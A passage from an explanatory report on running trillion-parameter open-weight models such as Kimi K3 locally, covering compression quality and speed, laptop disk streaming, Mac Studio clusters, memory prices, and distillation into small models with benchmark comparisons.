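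The names of compressed versions describe their bits per weight only loosely. Unsloth's "1-bit" version uses about 1.56 bits for each expert weight and more for everything else. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, another upload, averages 2.5 bits per expert weight, with 3 bits in roughly the first third of the layers and 2 bits in nearly all the others.

A smaller version of a model does not always run faster. Compressing only the experts to 1.56 bits cuts the memory K3 needs by more than half, but the data the chips read for each token by only about 12%, because most of that data comes from the other parts of the model. Unpacking the compressed weights also takes time. *Kimi K3 GGUF*, by qtum, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a 580 GB version with 4-bit attention that generated 6.8 tokens per second. Unsloth's 594 GB version, with 8-bit attention, generated 11.5 tokens per second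 on the same machine.

### Weight error and lost ability

In the same discussion on Moonshot AI's page, WASTE's developers report a weight error of 19.4% at 3 bits. Using 4 bits would lower it to 15.2%, which they judged too small an improvement to justify reading a third more data from disk. They don't define weight error, but it is presumably the same ratio as the 8% in the worked example. The 15.2% must come from a 4-bit code other than Moonshot's MXFP4, since leaving the experts in MXFP4 would add no error.

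A 19.4% weight error does not make a model 19.4% worse, because the effect of each error depends on the input that the layer multiplies the weight by. If that input is nearly always close to zero, the error has almost no effect. An equally large error in a weight with large inputs can change the answer, but only if it makes another token score higher than the one the model would have chosen.

For this reason, the better converters first run sample text through the model, record which inputs are strong, and round the weights applied to them more carefully. By Unsloth's measurements, this makes a large difference. Its 594 GB version has a perplexity of 2.58, compared with 54.56 for another group's 619 GB version and 1.46 for the original model on the same text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Unsloth was comparing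 its own work with a competitor's, and a faulty conversion could explain part of the gap. Still, the larger file was far worse, which could not have been predicted from its size.

In another case, WASTE answered sensibly with K3's experts at 3 bits, but its output collapsed when Bambini also cut the rest of the model from 4 bits to 3. He attributes the collapse to K3's training, which included rounding only for the experts. That may well be right, but another possible reason is that every token passes through the shared parts, while a badly rounded expert affects only the tokens sent to it.

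WASTE's developers report that the program's final outputs match a reference calculation to within a few parts per million. This can only test whether the program does its arithmetic correctly with the compressed weights, not whether compression is harmless, because expert weights that are off by 19% could not reproduce the original K3's outputs so exactly.

Comparing the two models' predictions is better than comparing their weights, but it can also mislead. The usual measure is KL divergence, which is zero when both models give every possible next token the same probability. A divergence that is tolerable when a model is changed in one way may make it unusable when it is changed in another. *WARP* (formerly *WASTE*) reports tests of K3 with fewer experts per token. With eight experts instead of the usual 16, the divergence was 0.037 and the continuations were the same on the prompts tested.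 With four, the divergence was still only 0.118, but the model stopped following the prompt within a few tokens. Unsloth's 2-bit XL version has a higher divergence, 0.178 on different text, yet it can write working programs.

Small disagreements also add up over a long answer. Unsloth compared 32 tokens of output from compressed and uncompressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B on each of 300 prompts, mostly from programming, agent and mathematics tests. A 1-bit version matched the original on about 77% of single tokens but only 8% of the 32-token stretches. A 2-bit version matched about 25% of the stretches. If disagreements fell at random, 77% agreement per token would leave about one stretch in 4,000 intact, so they seem to cluster in the harder passages. A different token is often just a synonym, and this measure does not distinguish synonyms from mistakes, so finding out what a compressed model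 can still do requires testing it on tasks.

### Tests on real tasks

NVIDIA (2026) made the most careful comparison for K3. It converted the experts to NVFP4 and attention from 16 bits to 8, then ran the original and converted models on the same six tests.

| Test | Original K3 | NVIDIA's version |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 58.4% | 58.6% |
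| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| Tau2-bench Telecom (customer service with tools) | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (multi-step work in a terminal) | 80.3% | 80.2% |

The average change is a tenth of a point. This shows that K3's attention works just as well at 8 bits. It is little evidence of whether the experts would work as well with fewer bits, because NVFP4 can reproduce most MXFP4 values exactly and uses slightly more space. The converted file is still about 1.6 TB.

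Switching between 4-bit formats can lower a model's accuracy. *Kimi-K2.6-MXFP4* re-rounded Moonshot's earlier K2.6, which was also released with 4-bit weights, to MXFP4, and its MMLU score fell from 89.62% to 89.05%. Some of that drop may come from the activations, which were also reduced to 4 bits.

Unsloth reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek V3.1, compressed to 3 bits per weight, scored 75.6% on Aider Polyglot, a test of editing code in several programming languages, and beat many uncompressed models. Unsloth did not give a score for the uncompressed DeepSeek V3.1 alongside it, so the loss from compression is unknown, but a model that scores this well is clearly still useful.

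Below 2 bits, the evidence conflicts. Unsloth found that 1-bit versions of Qwen3.8-27B looped, returned empty answers and failed to call tools. It advises against using them as agents and recommends them only for short factual questions. Yet in November 2026 the company reported agent scores for 1-bit versions of two other models, made with a newer method. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 65.8% on DeepSWE, a set of software engineering tasks, and 69.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 54.0% and 68.3%. Moonshot's DeepSWE score for the full K3 is 67.5%, possibly on a different version of the test. So a 1-bit model can still work as an agent, but the loss from compression can't be calculated because there are again no scores for the uncompressed models. Unsloth also says that models compressed with its new method use half as many tokens as other compressed versions of the same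 size. A badly compressed model may therefore take twice as long to reach the right answer.

Nobody seems to have published scores like these for K3 itself below 4 bits, only demonstrations. Unsloth ran the 1-bit version on four B200s at 36 tokens per second and had it write an animation of a bursting aquarium, shown alongside attempts by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. A user repeated the exercise with a 2-bit version, and a commenter noticed that the aquarium's glass had disappeared. Featherless calls the 861 GB version the smallest that still behaves like K3, but it offers no measurements and encourages readers to rent the model instead. The 861 GB version is the safer choice because of its 90.4% token agreement, and a government assessing the risk should probably assume that it keeps most of K3's ability until someone tests it.

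### How far compression can go

qtum tried to get K3 under 512 GiB, a common amount of memory in a large workstation or server, and ran into a floor. The smallest format that worked for the experts was the 1.56-bit one. The next one down, at 1.125 bits, keeps only the sign of each weight and one shared size for every 128 of them. It shrank the file to 467 GiB and raised the perplexity to 500,000. NVIDIA (2026) gives K3's vocabulary as 160,000 tokens, so the result was worse than picking tokens at random.

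Deleting experts did work. K3 uses its experts very unevenly. In one layer, the busiest expert handled 57,948 tokens of sample text and the least busy handled 52. qtum removed the 64 least important of the 896 experts in each layer, which reduced the file to 503 GiB. Perplexity rose from 1.92 to 1.96, which is within the margin of error.

However, that test used only about 6,000 tokens of Wikipedia, and the original K3's perplexity on them is 1.35, low enough to suggest that it has memorized much of the text. The ranking of the experts also came from a sample that was 90% code, English and Chinese. An expert rarely used on this material might be needed for Hungarian or organic chemistry, and a Wikipedia test in English would not reveal the loss. qtum warns in the notes that whatever the sample leaves out is sacrificed without any visible sign.

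All of these versions come from rounding the weights after training. A group with enough chips could train K3 further with 2-bit rounding in place, as Moonshot did at 4 bits, and would probably recover some of the quality these versions lose. The sign-only format was designed for models trained with that rounding from the start. Further training would take more hardware than running K3, but one group could do it once and publish the result for everyone.

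Even so, the saving is limited and can't be repeated. The smallest working version is 2.9 times smaller than Moonshot's file. It needs three or four B200s, while the original needs sixteen B200s or eight B300s. It would still fill seventeen of the largest consumer graphics cards, which have 32 GB each. At exactly 1 bit per weight, with no scales, K3 would take up 348 GB and fill eleven of those cards. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2, so one generation of growth offset almost all of the saving from the harshest compression.

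## Trillion-parameter models on laptops and linked desktops

The smallest working version of K3 takes up 540 GB, far more than a laptop's memory can hold. People have run K3 on a laptop anyway, and others have run the trillion-parameter K2 models that preceded it on an old workstation and on stacks of desktop Macs. They left most of the weights on disk, bought slower and cheaper memory, or linked several computers together. None of these machines contains a data center accelerator. They can run these models because a mixture-of-experts model uses only a few of its experts for each token.

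### Leaving the experts on disk

WASTE, the program that stores K3's experts at 3 bits per weight, runs on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. It keeps the parts that every token uses, such as attention and the shared experts, in memory. These are compressed to about 4 bits per weight and take up 27 GB. The routed experts stay on the laptop's solid-state disk. For each layer, WASTE reads the 16 experts that the router has picked and then does the arithmetic. It uses the leftover memory to cache recently used experts.

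The disk sets a speed limit. A routed expert has 33 million weights, which take up 12.4 MB at 3 bits each, and every token needs 16 experts in each of 92 layers:

16 × 92 × 12.4 MB = 18.2 GB per token

The developers report the same amount as 17 GB, measured in binary gigabytes. The disk delivers 12.8 GB per second, so reading takes 1.4 seconds per token. That would allow about 0.7 tokens per second if reading were the only step that took time.

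In July 2026 it generated 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second, or about one token every three seconds. According to the developers' breakdown, in a discussion on Moonshot AI's download page, reading experts took 53.5% of that time, or 1.6 seconds, which is close to the limit. Multiplying with the experts took another 20%, and attention took most of the rest. A graphics processor doesn't help much with this. Bambini found that the Mac's graphics processor was 22% slower than its ordinary processor, because the work consists of many small steps that each wait for the one before.

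The newer version, *WARP*, reaches 0.45 to 0.62 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro of the same kind. It predicts which experts the next layer will need and starts reading them early. The router still makes the final choice, so a wrong prediction wastes time but doesn't change the answer. In one logged run, the program needed 23,552 experts for 16 tokens. Of these, 38% were already in memory, so it read only about 11 GB per token from disk. Those 16 tokens took 27 seconds, compared with 49 seconds in July.

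When the developers raised the laptop's cache from 17 GB to 23 GB, speed fell from 0.63 tokens per second to less than 0.1, because the operating system ran short of memory and began moving data to disk. Cutting the cache to 3 GB reduced speed by only about 10%. A computer with 128 GB of memory could safely hold a much larger cache, and an AI-written review of the code predicts around one token per second on such a machine. That forecast deserves some suspicion, since Bambini's team had expected 1 to 1.5 tokens per second on the laptop before they tried it.

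At 0.6 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes 28 minutes, and K3 usually reasons at length before it answers. Processing a prompt is only a little faster than generating text. The July version processed prompts at 0.47 tokens per second, so an 8,000-token document would have taken almost five hours. An 896-by-896-pixel image takes about twelve minutes.

Models with fewer active parameters run faster. In March, Willison (2026) collected results from several users, one of whom ran Kimi K2.5 at about 1.7 tokens per second on a 128 GB Mac laptop. K2.5 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, compared with 104 billion active in K3. Another user ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.

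WASTE is too slow for conversation, but someone who can wait overnight for an answer can use it with no internet connection and no special hardware. The developers share the converted K3 over BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to each other. Once enough people have the file, shutting down any one server does not make it unavailable.

### Large amounts of slower memory

Ordinary computer memory is much faster than a disk, and a workstation or server can hold a lot of it, but it is expensive. For that reason, one hobbyist, a Reddit user called APFrisco, used Optane, a discontinued Intel product that is slower than ordinary memory and faster than a disk. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks used to run 1-trillion-parameter* describes the machine, which is built around a used Intel server processor. It has six 128 GB Optane sticks, 192 GB of ordinary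 memory that acts as a cache for them, and an RTX 3060, a gaming card with 12 GB of its own memory. It runs Kimi K2.5 at about 4 tokens per second.

Moonshot's K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and stores most of its weights at 4 bits, so it needs at least 16 GB of weights per token. If APFrisco used the 4-bit version, the machine reads at least 64 GB per second, five times what the laptop's disk can deliver. The machine's price is unknown, but APFrisco said the Optane cost far less than the same amount of ordinary memory. Intel no longer makes Optane, so only people who find used sticks can copy the design.

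K3 also runs from ordinary memory. *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarizes a user's test of a 2-bit version on a machine with 768 GB of DDR5 memory and two RTX 5090 gaming cards. The machine generated about 4 tokens per second and processed prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second.

A server needs about 1.5 TB of memory to hold K3 without further compression. A user on Moonshot AI's download page posted a plan to build one from used parts, with older DDR4 memory, for $6,230 to $9,150. The user predicted a speed of 3 to 6 tokens per second but hadn't built the machine, and both the price and the speed look optimistic.

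The speed estimate assumes that the server reads 25 GB per token. That figure is about right for K3's routed experts, but the other parts of the model add 111 GB. The plan puts those parts on two old graphics cards with a total of 64 GB of memory, where they fit only if compressed to 8 bits or less. If they stayed in the server's main memory, which supplies 300 to 340 GB per second, the server could generate at most about 2.3 tokens per second.

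The plan allows at most $6,000 for memory. Other users replied that shops were charging $1,800 for 128 GB of DDR4 and $2,000 for 128 GB of used DDR5, or $21,600 and $24,000 for 1.5 TB. New DDR5 would cost around $50,000. One user in China was paying much less, $90 for a 16 GB stick of DDR4, and had built two servers for about $5,000. Their combined 512 GB of memory is enough for a compressed K2 but not for K3.

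### Linking desktop computers

Apple's Mac Studio is a small desktop computer whose graphics processor can use nearly all of its memory, up to 512 GB. According to Willison, the 2025 model with the M3 Ultra chip has a memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second and performs 26 trillion operations per second. Four of them together have almost the same memory bandwidth as one H100, up to 25 times its memory, and about a tenth of its computing speed. They can therefore hold very large models and generate text at a decent speed, but they process prompts slowly.

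A cluster's speed depends as much on the link between the machines as on the machines themselves. In December 2025 Apple released software that lets one Mac write directly into another's memory over a Thunderbolt 5 cable, bypassing the operating system's networking code. *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* (Weinbach, 2025) reports that four Mac Studios linked this way ran Kimi K2 Thinking at about 25 tokens per second, compared with 5 over an ordinary connection on the same cables. *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* (Geerling, 2025) reports around 30 tokens per second from a cluster with the same amount of memory. Apple lent the machines for both tests.

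Geerling puts the delay per message at 300 microseconds without direct memory access and less than 50 with it. K2 has 61 layers, so tensor parallelism, which splits every layer across the machines, needs 122 exchanges per token, two per layer. If each exchange took one message, they would add up to 37 milliseconds per token without direct memory access and 6 with it. The measured difference between the two setups is far larger, at 160 milliseconds per token. Each exchange among four machines probably takes several messages, and the two setups may also split the model differently.

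Splitting the model by layers works with much slower connections. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes four small desktops, each with 128 GB of memory, linked by 5-gigabit Ethernet. Running K2.5 compressed to 375 GB, they generated 9.5 tokens per second with a short text and 8.3 with 8,192 tokens of context. But adding machines to a layer split adds memory without speeding up generation for a single user. In Geerling's tests, a program that splits by layers generally slowed down as he added Macs, while one that used direct memory access sped up.

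MindStudio's *How to Run Kimi K3 Locally on a 4-Mac Studio Cluster* reports that the hardware reviewer Alex Ziskind ran an 817 GB version of K3, about 2.4 bits per weight, on four linked Mac Studios with 512 GB each. The cluster read prompts at 238 tokens per second and wrote at 14.7. Two of these Macs should have enough memory for the same version, though MindStudio argues that two would not have been enough. A user who runs K2.7 on two such Macs set each one to give the model up to 493 GiB, or 1,059 GB for the pair. That would leave 242 GB after loading K3, which should cover long conversations because K3's KV cache is small. Two machines would write more slowly than four.

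The newest figures come from Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026), which tested Muse Spark Open, an open-weight model from Meta, on a cluster of four M5 Ultra Mac Studios, which Apple introduced in August. The Korean site KMUG's *맥 스튜디오 4대로 8,160억 매개변수 AI 모델 구동…초당 36토큰 넘어* (2026) reports that the model has 816 billion parameters and that the cluster generated 36.7 tokens per second with 8,192 tokens of context.

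| Machine and model | Price | Power | Tokens read per second | Tokens written per second | Hours to write a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB MacBook Pro, K3 at 3 bits (July) | a few thousand dollars | under 140 W | 0.47 | 0.33 | 842 |
| The same with the newer program | a few thousand dollars | under 140 W | | 0.6 | 463 |
| Optane workstation, K2.5 | unknown | under 850 W | | 4 | 69 |
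| 768 GB of DDR5 and two RTX 5090s, K3 at 2 bits | $12,000–24,000 for the memory | unknown | 50–70 | 4 | 69 |
| Four AMD desktops, K2.5 at 2 bits | unknown | unknown | 100 | 9.5 | 29 |
| Two M3 Ultra Mac Studios, K2.7 | about $19,000 in 2025 | under 500 W | 286 | 20 | 14 |
| Four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, K2 Thinking | $39,596 | under 450 W | | 25 | 11 |
| Four M3 Ultra Mac Studios, K3 at 2.4 bits | about $64,000 | under 1,000 W | 238 | 14.7 | 19 |
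| Four M5 Ultra Mac Studios, Muse Spark Open | from $43,196 | unknown | | 36.7 | 8 |

Several of the power figures are upper limits. The laptop's figure is the rating of Apple's largest charger, and the Optane machine's is that of its power supply. Two of the Mac entries use Geerling's figure of less than 250 watts per machine, while Weinbach measured less than 450 watts for all four machines together. Any of these computers could run from household sockets.

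The Mac clusters generate text at 15 to 37 tokens per second, faster than most people read, but they take some skill to run. Geerling's cluster often crashed, though he was testing prerelease software. A user wrote the guide to running K2.7 on two Macs, posted on the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2.7-Code*, after many hours of work and several restarts. One network setting returns to its default whenever a Mac restarts, and when it was wrong, the model's answers turned into gibberish after a request or two. When a Mac ran out of memory, the crashed program's memory stayed locked until the owner restarted both machines.

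### Slow reading and agents

Reading a prompt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 208 billion operations per token for K3. Four M3 Ultras can do 104 trillion operations per second, so they can read at most 500 tokens per second. Ziskind's cluster reached about half that speed. The wait is a few seconds for a short question, but longer for a coding agent, which loads program files, test results and the record of its earlier steps into the prompt.

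Users on the K2.7 page disagreed about whether a prompt-reading speed of 286 tokens per second is usable. One said it wasn't, because an agent's prompt quickly grows to between 60,000 and 80,000 tokens, which take about four minutes to read. Another replied that a model of that quality was worth the wait, and that a careful user wouldn't put so much into the prompt.

The total wait depends on how often the model has to reread the conversation. A server can keep the KV cache between steps so that the model reads only what is new. The setup in the K2.7 guide turns this off, so the cluster rereads the whole conversation at every step. If an agent takes twenty steps with 60,000 tokens of history and writes 500 tokens at each step, the two Macs spend 70 minutes reading and only eight minutes writing. With the cache kept, the reading would take a few minutes plus the time to read whatever each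 step adds. The laptop would need 35 hours to read those 60,000 tokens once.

Ziskind gave his K3 cluster a real programming job, building a web dashboard with tests, and it took about four hours. A cloud service produced a comparable result in about 15 minutes, but it used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, so some of the difference in speed may come from the models. Four hours is still fast enough for someone who can start the job in the morning and collect the result after lunch.

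Apple (2026) advertises that the M5 Ultra processes prompts up to four times as fast as the M3 Ultra and has 50% more memory bandwidth. At the full fourfold speedup, the two-Mac cluster would process a 60,000-token prompt in under a minute.

### One user or many

Batching makes each additional user cheap in a data center, but desktop machines gain much less from it.

Batching is less effective on the laptop when different users need different experts. Each token uses 16 of the 896 experts in a layer of K3, so tokens from ten users require 160 selections. If these were random, they would include about 148 different experts. The disk would have to read about nine times as much as for one user, and batching would save only 8%. Real selections overlap more. WASTE cut its disk reads by a factor of 2.35 when it processed a 16-token prompt as a group, whereas random selections would have given a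 factor of 1.14. But those tokens came from one text, and different users' conversations have less in common. WASTE doesn't batch separate requests.

The Macs hold all the weights in memory and could gain more from serving several users at once. In its original format, K3 needs 137 GB of weights per token, of which 111 GB are the same for every user. Under the same assumption, ten users would need about 350 GB per step, so each would get roughly 40% of a lone user's speed. On Ziskind's cluster, each would get about 6 tokens per second if the compressed version behaved the same way.

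An H100 running a dense model gains from larger batches up to about 300 users. By the same calculation, the M3 Ultra stops gaining at 32, because it has much less computing power relative to its memory bandwidth. Processing prompts also uses that computing power. If ten people each sent the K3 cluster a 10,000-token prompt at the same moment, the last of them would wait seven minutes for the first word of a reply.

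For comparison, one B200 chip in a data center handles 3,449 tokens per second on K2.6 while giving each user 50 tokens per second, according to SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*. Weinbach estimates that a B200 server has at least 50 times the throughput of four Macs and uses 50 times the power. The power figure looks too high, since Nvidia rates its newer eight-chip server at about 14 kilowatts, roughly 30 times what the Macs used.

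Selling access to such a cluster would therefore be a poor business. If Ziskind's four Macs ran without a break for a year, they would generate 464 million tokens, which Moonshot would sell for about $7,000. The machines cost nine times that. People run these clusters because they want privacy, want a model that nobody can take away or alter, or already own the computers. Weinbach suggests that an office could link the Mac Studios its staff use for other work.

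### Memory prices at the end of 2026

A shortage of memory chips has made these setups more expensive. In March 2025 a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory cost $9,499. Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 and the 256 GB one by May, leaving M3 Ultra buyers with only 96 GB, according to TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM*. So when Moonshot released K3 in July, nobody could order new Macs like the ones in Ziskind's cluster.

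The 512 GB option returned on October 28 with the M5 Ultra. *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026) gives a starting price of $22,299 and delivery in late November or early December. TechRadar calculates that each extra gigabyte now costs $37.26, up from $9.62 in 2025. It also cites research firm IDC's figure that memory costs rose roughly 350% in a year, so Apple is probably passing on higher memory costs more than increasing its margin.

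Upgrading a Mac from 96 GB to 256 GB of memory costs $25 per gigabyte, and going from 256 GB to 512 GB costs $45 per gigabyte. Two Macs with 256 GB are therefore slightly cheaper than one with 512 GB, and together they have twice the bandwidth and computing power. Muse Spark Open, which takes up 493 GB, runs on either two 512 GB Macs or four 256 GB Macs. Apple's limit is 512 GB per machine, but Nvidia sells a desktop computer with 748 GB for almost $91,100, according to a TechRadar headline. It could hold the 594 GB version of K3 without being linked to another machine.

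To run K3 as Moonshot released it, without losing anything to compression, a buyer would need four 512 GB Macs at a total of $89,196. Each has 493 GiB available, so together they can hold the 1,454 GiB of weights with more than 500 GiB to spare. Their combined bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second would allow up to 35 tokens per second, though Ziskind's result suggests the real speed would be well below that. The four machines would have cost about $38,000 in 2025. Even at the new price, they cost less than a fifth of what an eight-chip B300 server sold for in 2025.

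## Small models taught by large ones

Running K3 at home means either waiting overnight for an answer or spending tens of thousands of dollars on linked computers. A model with around 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth of K3's size, runs at a comfortable speed on a single gaming card. Models of this size have improved a lot since 2024, partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a small model (the student) on the output of a large one (the teacher). The student learns to produce similar text without copying any of the teacher's weights or growing in size.

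### Three ways to learn from a teacher

The simplest way for a large model (the teacher) to train a small one (the student) is through its written answers. The developer sends the teacher a large set of questions, throws out the bad answers, and trains the student to predict the rest one token at a time. Suppose the teacher completed "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", and the student had given that word a probability of 50%. The student's loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Anyone who can buy answers from the teacher can use this method.

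A developer can also train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a written answer reveals only the one it picked. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean popularized this kind of training in 2015. A common loss is the KL divergence, which Unsloth also uses to compare compressed models with their originals. For each position in the text:

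loss = sum over all tokens of p(teacher) × ln(p(teacher) ÷ p(student))

If the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, and the student gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, the loss is 0.37. From this one position, the student learns that Sydney is a more likely mistake than Melbourne, and by how much. It would need many examples to learn this from written answers alone. But this method requires the teacher's probabilities, and while open weights give the developer all of them, paid services reveal a few at most.

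Both methods train the student on text that the teacher wrote, so the student doesn't learn to recover from mistakes that the teacher would not make. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write its own attempt. The teacher then calculates the probability that it would have written each token in that attempt. The penalty for a token is ln(p(student) ÷ p(teacher)). With the same numbers, the student receives a penalty of 1.61 for writing "Sydney" and a reward of 0.59 for writing "Canberra". Because the teacher only processes existing text, its share of the work is prefill, which uses the chips far more efficiently than decode.

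Alibaba's technical report on its Qwen3 models (2025) compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. An 8-billion-parameter student started at 55.0% on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics contest. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 GPU hours. Distillation probably achieved more with less computation because the teacher scores every token, while the checking program gives only one result for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

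### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

DeepSeek made distillation famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that reasons at length before it answers. It also released six smaller student models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek built these from base models that Alibaba and Meta had already published, and trained them only on written answers. Of the about 800,000 training examples, 600,000 were worked solutions to reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions.

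DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could have learned the same skills without a teacher. It took the base model of its 32-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-32B, and applied reinforcement learning to it directly for more than 10,000 steps. These are the scores from DeepSeek's paper:

| Test | R1 (teacher) | 32B student | 32B with reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8% | 72.6% | 47.0% |
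| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 97.3% | 94.3% | 91.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 62.1% | 55.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 57.2% | 40.2% |

The student scored within ten points of a teacher twenty times its size on every test, and it takes up about 17 GB at 4 bits per weight. The model trained without a teacher scored far below the student on the harder problems. DeepSeek concluded that small models trained without a teacher need enormous computing power and may still not match distilled ones.

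That conclusion rests on one training run, and Alibaba weakened it two months later with QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained mainly with reinforcement learning. In the scores Epoch AI collected, QwQ-32B got 48 on the Artificial Analysis index and R1's student got 41, though the student was slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond, 62% to 59%. Alibaba gave few details of QwQ's earlier training, which may have included a teacher's answers. Still, a teacher seems to make training a small model much easier without being necessary.

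Training a small model this way can take very little data and time. A group led by researchers at Stanford University trained another Qwen2.5 model of 32 billion parameters on only 1,000 worked solutions, which took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. Trained on solutions from Google's Gemini, the model scored 59.6% on GPQA Diamond. Trained on R1's solutions to the same questions, it scored 63.6%, as high as R1's own distilled model, but only about 57% on AIME 2024.

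At K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, 800,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each would cost $60,000, and 1,000 of them would cost $75. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on the larger set takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP per pass, or about three days on eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 4,500 times as much computation for a model of the same size. A small group can therefore afford to make a student only because a large company has already trained the base model and released it for free.

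### One gaming card against the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how far the best models that fit on one gaming card lagged behind the best models overall. It worked out how large a model the card could hold, assuming 4-bit weights at 0.54 bytes per parameter, 6.6 GiB for the KV cache of an 8,000-token conversation, and 2 GiB of working space. The limit was about 27 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Epoch then fitted one straight line to the scores over time of the best models under the limit and another to the scores of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the lines.

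| Measure | Average lag of single-card models |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' votes between two answers) | 12.4 months |

The first three measures overlap because the index included the other two tests at the time. The lag was longest in users' votes, but small models were also gaining fastest there, by 125 points a year compared with 80 for the frontier.

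Epoch AI's size limits depend heavily on the cache. It notes that a 20,000-token answer, normal for a reasoning model, would need a 15 GiB cache, which would lower the RTX 5090's limit to about 25 billion parameters. But the 6.6 GiB it assumes for 8,000 tokens is more than twice what the 70-billion-parameter model in the first section needs, even with that model's cache at 16 bits. Models with compact caches can therefore be larger than Epoch AI assumed.

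Epoch AI also warned that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain how a developer can do this for a public benchmark by building practice environments that closely mimic the test's tasks and training the model on them. This raises the model's score but may not improve its skill at other work.

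Epoch AI had not repeated the single-card comparison by late October 2026. The closest thing to an update is Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (April 2026). Eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 on the index, the same as GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting. That suggests the lag hadn't changed much, though GPT-5 scores higher at its top setting.

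In August 2026 Alibaba's next version, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, pointed out that this was one point below GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. Claude Opus 5, the leading model, had scored 61 in July on a slightly earlier version of the index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). By these numbers, a model that fits on a gaming card scored nearly as high as models that need a server, and nine points below the best in the world.

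### Private tests and agent work

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index so that 60% of it depends on test questions or answers that developers can't see. Qwen3.8-27B now scores 20 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*) and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), so the gap has widened from nine points to 45.

Tuning for public benchmarks can explain only some of that. Anthropic's best model also improved between July and November, and the new tasks are harder, which separates models that had similar scores near the top of the easier test. Kimi K3.1 Pro shows the effect of the change in tests more clearly, because Artificial Analysis compared it with the frontier on both versions at about the same time. Its distance from the leader grew from 3 points to 12. Nobody has published the scores for older frontier models needed to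 convert Qwen3.8-27B's 20-point gap into months, but the six-month figure is best treated as a lower bound.

The evidence on agents is mixed. In April, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort on Artificial Analysis' group of agent tests, 55 to 46, so small models had made real gains in work that involves many steps and tools. On harder tests in October, however, even open-weight models too large for a gaming card trailed far behind closed models. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of tasks graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change, the best open-weight model scored 28% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46%. On a set of scientific research tasks, the best model with released weights scored 13%, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

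A small model can also do well on published tests and fail at the actual job. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026, with 26 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that the model beats Qwen3.8-27B on most published coding benchmarks and writes about 200 tokens per second on two older gaming cards. The first independent test of real coding work ranked it below Qwen, because it read the code and then didn't edit any files. That is only one test, but the published benchmarks hadn't revealed the problem, which a user would notice within minutes.

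Small models can close some of the gap with large ones by reasoning for longer. Qwen3.8-27B scores 10 on the new index when it answers directly and 20 at its highest reasoning setting, but its average time per task rises from 13 minutes to 29. That wait is acceptable for somebody running the model on their own graphics card. Extra reasoning helps much less when the model lacks the facts a task requires.

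### How many facts fit in a small model

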